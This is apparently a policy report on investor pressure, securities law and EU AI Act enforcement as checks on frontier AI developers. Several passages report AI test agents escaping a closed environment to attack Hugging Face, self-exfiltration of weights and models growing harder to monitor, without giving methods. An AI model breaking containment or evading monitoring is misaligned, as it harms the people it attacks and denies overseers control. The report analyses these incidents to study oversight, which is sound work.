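OpenAI submitted a draft S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It does not appear to have published the filing by early December. It would have to do so at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors.

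The broadest study of such disclosures, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), examined more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 companies across five years. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Companies most often wrote about legal and competitive risks, and many warnings were generic or gave little detail about how the company would reduce the risk.

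The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025* found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A separate review by the Autonomy Institute, cited in Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*, found that 380 of 503 filings had added or expanded AI risk factors in 2025. Most of these companies use AI rather than train frontier models, and neither count measures whether companies became safer after adding a warning.

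### The cost of capital

Investors can affect a company's conduct through the price they pay for its shares. If buyers had considered Anthropic's containment weak and offered 10% less, the same number of new shares would have raised about $7.9 billion less. Anthropic would then have had a reason to spend up to that amount on containment that buyers could see and trust. But the discount has to depend on the company's own precautions, because taking more care would gain a developer nothing if investors marked down every AI developer equally.

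The longest warnings did not make capital scarce for Anthropic. The company priced its shares above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors may have discounted the shares for the danger and still found them attractive. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so even a substantial discount would not have forced it to change course.

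Share prices also cannot properly reflect the risk of human extinction. An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by selling Anthropic shares and buying government bonds, because both would be worthless afterwards. The risk gives investors no reason to prefer one asset to the other, so it barely affects the price of either. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the question in its title as a joke, with a list of invented risk factors.

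A better test of investors' attitudes came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). At the offering valuation, that rise is worth about $105 billion.

The delay probably does not explain the whole rise. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the company published new cryptography results the same day, so investors may have been responding to evidence of a very capable model. Six weeks is also a short delay, and Amodei presented it as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. The episode is evidence against the belief that shareholders will punish any developer that slows down,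 but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

### Votes and shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company elect its directors and can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a policy and do not bind the company even if they pass, but they can still embarrass managers. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a measure that management opposed.

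The SEC has since made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. Its staff used to review companies' reasons for excluding proposals, but in November 2025 they announced that they would stop doing so in most cases for the proxy season ending in September 2026. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal about dangerous-capability tests could rely largely on its own lawyers' judgment, although the shareholder could still sue. The change needed no vote in Congress, so shareholder proposals are not a very durable form of pressure.

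Founders' control is a larger obstacle. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority at Alphabet. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so a large vote there would be harder to ignore.

Anthropic has gone further than most. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, including these four:

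| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, from a single share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, from a single share |

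A safety proposal that the founders opposed would lose by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A shareholder voted for it. The public's votes count only when most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F share is then voted the same way as the Class A shares. The founders keep this power even after giving away nearly all their shares, until fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

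Anthropic wanted supervoting power for its founders to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. With that protection, the founders can ignore shareholders who demand more testing as well as those who demand a faster release. Safety then depends on the beliefs of the seven founders, which outsiders can do little to change.

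The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to look after the company's public mission. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, so they have no financial stake in a quick release. The four serving trustees are the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the offering, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. Investors therefore had trouble judging how secure the Trust's power was.

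Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace directors who took reckless risks, which makes it more relevant to catastrophic risk than any shareholder vote. But because Anthropic created it voluntarily and its trustees choose their own successors, it is closer to a well-designed pledge than to outside pressure.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock sue to enforce that duty, without needing to win a vote. A foundation worried about AI could easily buy that much, but it would probably lose the lawsuit. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved the decision.

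Investors have so far used their influence mainly to ask about money. When SpaceX filed for its initial public offering, SOC Investment Group complained that the filing left out important facts about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the group's letter covered staff departures, a post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt", and whether SpaceX should have written down the value of its AI assets. Staff departures could weaken a developer's safety work, but SOC raised them as a concern about the value of the business.

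### When safety claims prove false

A securities-fraud suit could make a broken safety promise very expensive. Suppose a listed developer says that staff watch every test of a dangerous agent, and investors later learn that nobody was watching. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion and its shares fell by 5% as a result, shareholders would lose $75 billion, more than 800 times the $88 million that California might win over the hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack.

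The company would have to pay far less than $75 billion. Only people who bought while the false claim was inflating the price could recover, and they would have to show how much of their loss came from the false claim rather than the accident. For claims about the registration statement, the law also limits recovery to the offering price of each share, which caps the total for Anthropic's 980 million shares at about $81 billion. Companies usually settle for a small fraction of investors' losses, and their insurers often pay part of the settlement.

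Suits and prosecutions in 2025 concerned exaggerated claims about AI's capabilities rather than its safety. In April, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases that workers were completing by hand. In June, shareholders sued Apple over its statements about how soon a more capable Siri would arrive. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) predicts that the growth in disclosures will give plaintiffs more material for lawsuits. As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a frontier developer over false claims about containment or dangerous-capability tests.

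OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its assurances about secure, closely watched testing are already at issue in California's suit, and shareholders of a listed company could have sued for fraud over similar statements. Investors in a private company can also sue for fraud, but they cannot use a daily share price to show how much they lost because of the falsehood, and they may not want to damage a company they still own.

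Fraud suits are more relevant to safety than risk factors are, because a developer can avoid liability by making its promises true. But it can also do so by promising less. Judges routinely dismiss claims over vague statements, such as a commitment to safety, reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Lawyers will therefore prefer vague language unless the developer has a reason to be specific. It may need to be specific if its customers pay for reliable safeguards, and S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

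Changes in policy can also weaken investor pressure. In September 2025, the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up a company's public offering over a requirement that shareholders take their claims to private arbitration. Arbitration would keep much of the evidence out of public view and make it harder for shareholders with small losses to combine their claims.

### Whether investors want catastrophic-risk spending

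Investors can push developers towards safety only if they want the developers to spend money on it. Law professors such as Madison Condon have argued, mainly about climate change, that investors who own a little of every company should want each one to avoid harming the rest. A pension fund with shares across the whole market, for example, would lose money in an AI catastrophe on its shares in airlines, banks and shops.

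Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could add $20 billion to its value by skipping two months of testing. Doing so would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and the catastrophe would destroy the developer and $20 trillion of value in other companies.

| Expected effect | Shareholders in the developer only | Shareholders in every company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an earlier release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
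| Loss of the developer | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Losses at other companies | None | −$40 billion |
| Total | $18 billion | −$22 billion |

Skipping the testing would appeal to an investor who owned only the developer, but not to one who owned the whole market. Their interests diverge further if the developer takes part of its $20 billion from rivals, because the diversified investor also owns shares in those rivals.

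The argument is sound for diversified owners, but the people with the votes at Anthropic are not diversified. Each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion in one company.

Fund managers have little incentive to press AI developers about risk. A manager who paid experts to examine a developer's containment measures would bear the whole cost, while competing funds invested across the market would share the benefit. Large funds that jointly asked rival developers to slow down could be accused of conspiring to restrict output, as several Republican-led states have alleged of shareholders in competing coal companies. Many of these funds also own chip makers and cloud companies that profit from faster AI development.

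Even a perfectly diversified investor would have little financial reason to prevent some serious harms. A disaster that killed many people without much reducing corporate profits would barely affect the investor's returns. Some shareholders do care about such deaths, but for ethical rather than financial reasons.

Share prices after the November midterms are a rough test of what investors want. The Democrats' victory on November 3 made stricter AI rules more likely. On November 19, US share indexes, which include many large technology companies, hit seven-month lows, according to Stan. If investors were selling because they expected stricter rules, they evidently thought the rules would cost them more than they would save by preventing disasters.

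That reading is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Interest rates, expected taxes or doubts about the enormous spending on data centres could also have lowered prices, and when the fall began cannot be determined from a seven-month low. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the same day, even though a safety law would affect it more than almost any other company. A fairer test would compare frontier developers' shares with those of other technology companies in the hours after the results.

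A fall caused by regulation would still not prove that investors oppose spending on safety. They might fear badly written rules. They might also dislike one developer bearing a cost its rivals avoid, but accept the same precautions if every developer had to take them.

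## What EU law requires of American developers

The European Union's AI Act imposes the same safety duties on every company that offers a powerful AI model in Europe, so a careful developer's competitors must pay to meet them too. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. For the first year, however, the European Commission (the EU's executive) could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained those powers on August 2, 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

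### Why the act binds a company in California

The act applies to whoever places a model on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. Guidance from the European Commission defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. OpenAI supplies a model when it lets people in Paris use ChatGPT for free. A company may also supply one by publishing its weights for Europeans to download. Before offering a model in the EU, a developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative there whom officials can contact.

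The rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer, not its customers. A Berlin bank that buys ChatGPT licences for its staff does not have to check whether OpenAI has tested the model properly. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it changes the model a great deal. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

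The act can apply even to a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service that the company sells in Europe, or if it affects the rights of people there. But the act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer can also avoid the act by keeping a model and everything that depends on it out of Europe, but it would then lose European customers.

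### The duties under Article 55

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models. The act presumes a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also add a model that took less computing power if it is just as capable.

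Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so officials can find out about a model before it is finished. A developer may contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. According to the European Commission, it generally cannot do so by pointing to its safeguards, because safeguards reduce a danger without changing what the model can do.

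Article 55 of the act sets out four duties for these developers. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and unauthorised access. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

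EU law covers catastrophic-risk practices more broadly than any lawsuit, insurance policy or securities rule does. Neither age checks nor a paragraph of warnings in a prospectus would satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act.

The act gives models that were on sale before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats every version that comes from the same main training run as one model. If a company put a model on sale in spring 2025 and released an improved version from the same run under a new name in late 2026, the new version could stay outside the rules until August 2027. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this applies, because companies rarely reveal which training run a product comes from.

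### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to supply details that Article 55 leaves out, such as how much testing is enough and what a risk assessment should contain. The Commission approved the code in 2025 as an adequate way to comply. Developers can decline to sign it but must still meet the legal duties behind it, whereas a pledge such as the Seoul commitments has no such duties behind it.

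Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains which levels it would accept. It then has to examine each new model for at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For this it runs evaluations, normally with some independent outside testers, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.

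Next, the developer compares the results with its own risk levels, leaving a margin for error. If tests showed that a new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and that risk was unacceptable under the developer's framework, the developer would have to add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. Before release, it sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also protect the model's weights from outside hackers and its own employees, and keep monitoring for problems after release.

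These steps would give an official a clear view of a decision that developers otherwise make in private. The main weakness is that the developer sets its own acceptable level of risk. A company that accepts high risk could follow every step and still release a model that a more cautious rival would withhold, unless the Commission intervened.

For incidents, the code leaves less to the company's judgment. It sets a deadline for the first report, which runs from the moment the developer learns of its model's involvement:

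| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's S.B. 53 generally allows 15 days to report an incident. Under the code, a developer could have to report a chatbot user's suicide within ten days if it learned that its model had contributed. The attack on Hugging Face arguably belongs in the second row. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on July 19, so it would have had until July 24 to report the attack.

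JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of their incidents. But the Chinese-language report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident cannot help while the developer is unaware of it, as OpenAI was for days.

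### Who signed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The chapters it rejected concern copyright and documentation, so its partial signature is nearly as good as a full one for catastrophic risk.

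Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta must still comply with Article 55. A developer that rejects the code must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate, and it can expect more questions. A signatory can refer to steps the Commission has already approved, and the act lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

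Signing the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate, which probably explains why so many American companies signed. Their signatures are weak evidence of how well they follow it. The Commission promised that, during the code's first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith and help them catch up.

### The Brussels effect

European rules can also change how a company behaves in America. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. It occurs when companies follow one market's strict rules everywhere because making separate versions would cost more. Apple, for instance, switched the iPhone to USB-C charging worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline that applied only to phones sold in Europe.

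Bradford argues that the Brussels effect needs a market too large to abandon, officials able to enforce the rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as the EU's 450 million consumers, rather than a company's headquarters, which can be relocated to avoid a tax. Last, the product must be hard to split into separate versions for different markets, so that complying in one place more or less means complying everywhere.

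Frontier AI meets the first condition for companies that want to sell worldwide, although not for every product. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep its next models able to handle images and sound out of the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. Whether developers can divide their compliance depends on the duty:

| Duty | Can a developer comply for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Hardly, if it sells the same model everywhere |
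| Risk mitigation | Partly, because filters can differ by country but training cannot |
| Incident reporting | Yes, by telling only the AI Office |
| Cybersecurity | Hardly, because thieves need only one poorly guarded copy of the weights |

The effect should therefore be strongest for security, because a developer that protects its weights in a Californian data centre to comply with EU law also protects Americans. It should be weakest for decisions to delay a release. A developer could launch a model in the United States, finish its European paperwork over the next two months, and only then offer the model in the EU. Americans would have used the model before the tests were complete, and a pathogen released in America could still reach Europe.

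Competition gives developers more reason to delay a release only in Europe. If a rival has just released a better model, a developer that waits everywhere could lose customers in its largest market, while one that waits only in Europe would lose fewer. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to lead to common security measures than to common release dates.

### What the duties have added to existing practice

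Most of the safety frameworks that people associate with the code are older than it is. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI also published an account of its dangerous-capability tests for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before Article 55 applied. The EU could hardly have caused these documents, and some of the code's ideas came from them.

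xAI is a more plausible example of European influence. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a finished one that August, weeks after signing the code's safety chapter. But it had also promised a framework at Seoul in 2024, so the timing does not settle the matter. Since January 2026, S.B. 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks anyway.

The model reports are a clearer addition, because companies previously had no duty to explain a release decision to a regulator. The public cannot judge the reports, however, because the full versions go to the AI Office in confidence. Under the code, companies need to publish summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. There seems to be no public example of a developer running a dangerous-capability test only because of Article 55.

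EU law separately requires developers of all general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had given only cursory information or none.

Critics also want the EU itself to verify what companies privately tell officials about computing power and test results. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Their concern is reasonable, since a company could avoid Article 55 by understating its computing power. But the Commission now has the legal powers to check.

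### Enforcement powers and fines

The EU has postponed other parts of the act, including the rules for high-risk uses such as AI in hiring, which now start in December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the delay was still under negotiation that it would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access to the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these evaluations can take place before a model's release. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary.

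A rule in force since August 10, 2026 covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the steps towards a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises it. The Commission opens proceedings and presents preliminary findings, and the company can see the file and respond in writing. A fined company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

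The European Commission can itself fine a company for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer, although the company can appeal afterwards. This gives it an advantage over an American attorney general. California sued OpenAI partly to get documents it had already subpoenaed, because only a judge could enforce the demand.

The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and complaints. These channels could matter a great deal for intrusions that victims never notice, because an employee who reads the test logs may be the only person outside management who knows about them.

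Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

A $1.5 billion fine would be 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of S.B. 53. Even a 1% chance of it would cost the developer $15 million on average, so the developer would save money by spending $3 million on containment, as in the earlier example, if that removed the risk. But the fine equals only about 11 days of the company's revenue. A developer would not accept two more months of testing to avoid it if skipping that testing added $20 billion to the company's value, as in the example of the diversified investor.

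Exclusion from the market is a larger threat. If that developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it $10 billion a year in sales. European businesses would lose the models too, so the Commission would probably reserve a ban for an emergency. A ban could also be the EU's most useful power in the mass-casualty case, because officials could impose it before anyone died, whether or not the developer could pay for the damage. But withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to make a pathogen.

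### The first requests for information

Press reports give different dates for the Commission's first formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on August 26, 2026, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to August 24, which fits Virkkunen's account. The requests were about a week old when Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) appeared on September 1.

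The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions. It asked a smaller group of companies with the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen did not name the smaller group, and said that some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

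The Commission's safety questions bear directly on catastrophic-risk practices. It asked how developers prevent people or an AI system from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said on October 9 that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

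A company that ignores the Commission's first request does not face an immediate fine, but Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request and that a company risks a penalty if it fails to answer that one. A developer can therefore gain only limited time by staying silent.

Officials' language became sharper in September. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9, the act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on models escaping control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation.

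Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by that day the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. Uuk writes that officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

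These questions go further than the public record in some respects. An honest answer from OpenAI, for example, would have to cover some of the losses of control that California is still trying to investigate. But the answers are confidential, so competitors and victims may learn nothing from them. It is also too early to attribute any particular change in how the two companies contain their agents to the requests, because both had begun to strengthen their safeguards before the requests arrived.

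On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or restricted a model under the act by then. If it opens a case over the summer's break-ins, it will have to show that the act covers models that are being tested.

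## Where the EU's reach is contested

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal OpenAI test, so the company has a serious argument that EU law did not apply to them. The AI Act's strictest duties cover models placed on the European market, and the act exempts much of the research and testing done before that. Bertuzzi (2025) listed this among the act's unsettled points in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* in April 2025, four months before the duties took effect.

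### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before that point, according to Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, a copy of the legal text. Both exceptions end once the model is on the market. Article 2(6) has no such cutoff, but it covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research.

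*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. OpenAI and Anthropic test models largely because they hope to sell them, so Article 2(8) fits this testing better than Article 2(6).

The exemption in Article 2(8) is sensible in purpose, because many experimental models never reach a customer. Without it, the Commission could end up supervising experiments in California that would never affect anyone in Europe. But the exemption makes sense only if a model under test stays on the systems where the company put it.

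Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could try to use that phrase against Anthropic, which mistakenly left its tests connected to the live internet. The act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits Anthropic's accident poorly, because Anthropic meant to run a simulation. It fits OpenAI's case even less well, because OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment first.

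### Whether internal use counts

Companies often use a model themselves well before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes. Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. His memorandum examines four phrases in Article 2 that might bring internal use under the act. Each is easier to apply to some situations than to a test in California:

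| Phrase in Article 2 | Internal use that might qualify | Difficulty with a test in California |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service | Staff use the system in the EU | The use takes place in the United States |
| Placing a system on the market | A product sold in Europe depends on the system | No product depends on an agent that is only under test |
| Deployers located in the EU | Engineers in a Dublin office run the system | The engineers are American staff |
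| Output used in the EU | The system writes software that Europeans use | A break-in is an odd kind of "use" |

All four phrases concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, but Article 55 applies to general-purpose models. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital also supports the Commission's view that purely internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or affects people's rights.

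An agent that maintains ChatGPT's code could well be essential to ChatGPT, but a hacking test is not, so the Commission would probably have to argue that the intrusions affected people's rights. That argument would have some force if the database that one of Anthropic's models reached held data about Europeans.

Pistillo concludes that the act covers a model deployed internally unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. He thinks the testing that comes before internal deployment arguably falls outside the act. Even this broad reading could therefore exclude the July attack, because a model that OpenAI was only evaluating would be exempt until staff began using it for everyday work.

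The exception for scientific research is also a problem, because developers increasingly use models to help build better ones. A company could call that work scientific research even though the results go into commercial products. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a broad exception would leave out a danger the code names. California's S.B. 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, while the EU act doesn't specify whether it covers such use.

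### The Commission's argument

The Commission accepts that testing is exempt but argues that an escape, which it compares to a virus leaving a laboratory, can end the exemption. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an official told Euronews anonymously, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

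Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. His reading fits the wording better, because placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and the agent's attack on Hugging Face was not a commercial supply by OpenAI.

The comparison with a virus also leaves out the rules that laboratories must follow before anything leaks. On the Commission's theory, a developer would have no enforceable duty to contain a model under test until containment had failed, so Article 55, much like a lawsuit, would apply only after the failure. Enforcement would also depend on where the agent went. The same attack on a company with only American customers would fall outside the act.

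Officials would have a stronger case if they started from models already on sale. The Next Web identified one of the two OpenAI models in the attack as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was selling a version of Sol in Europe at the time, Article 55 arguably also covered an experimental version from the same training run.

The Code of Practice also expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Officials could therefore ask how OpenAI had tested any model that it later sold in the EU. Such questions would not cover a model that never went on sale, and a developer might withhold a model because it was too dangerous.

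Timing is another difficulty, because the attack came before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 55. EU law generally bars authorities from imposing a penalty that did not exist when the conduct occurred. The Commission may therefore need to show that weak containment or poor risk assessment continued into August.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Euractiv described OpenAI's notice of the attack as a notification under the AI Act. If that is right, it would be slightly awkward for OpenAI to argue that the act does not apply, although the company may have notified the regulator only as a precaution.

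The AI Office sent its formal requests because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly what was missing, but it asked where the incidents had affected the EU, and the Commission's theory depends on such an effect. A formal request also exposes a company to a fine if it answers selectively.

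The act's scientific panel raised broader concerns with Virkkunen in October. It said that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. It also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. If incidents are going unreported, an inquiry limited to the two companies that disclosed theirs could miss developers that haven't.

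Stanciuc writes that in early December, while the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and preparing formal proceedings, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would do more for safety than the comparison with a virus, because a developer could be at fault for poor precautions wherever its agent went, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption for testing.

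EU judges would make the final decision on either theory, which can take years. Intel contested a €1.06 billion competition fine from 2009 until October 2024, when the EU's top court upheld its annulment. Until judges rule on the AI Act, OpenAI and Anthropic have to allow for the possibility that the Commission is right.

### The AI Office's staff

Even where the testing exemption does not remove a duty, a shortage of staff could keep officials from enforcing it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that about 40 people at the office work on AI safety. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times gave a similar figure for the safety unit in late September. It is unclear how many of the 38 new staff due in July joined that unit.

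If 40 officials each read 50 runs a day, they would need about 14 weeks to check Anthropic's review of its own 141,006 test runs by hand. Software could do much of the searching, but officials would still have to judge whether it had missed anything.

The European Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It is still working out how model evaluations should run, and its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject.

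Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Limited staffing will hold back technical investigations more than other enforcement work, because a small team will struggle to prove that a company's containment was inadequate, though it can easily prove that the company ignored a letter.

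### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law meant to reduce the burden on companies. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that one result, Regulation 2026/1744, delayed the rules for most high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. The regulation gave OpenAI no extra time to comply with Article 55.

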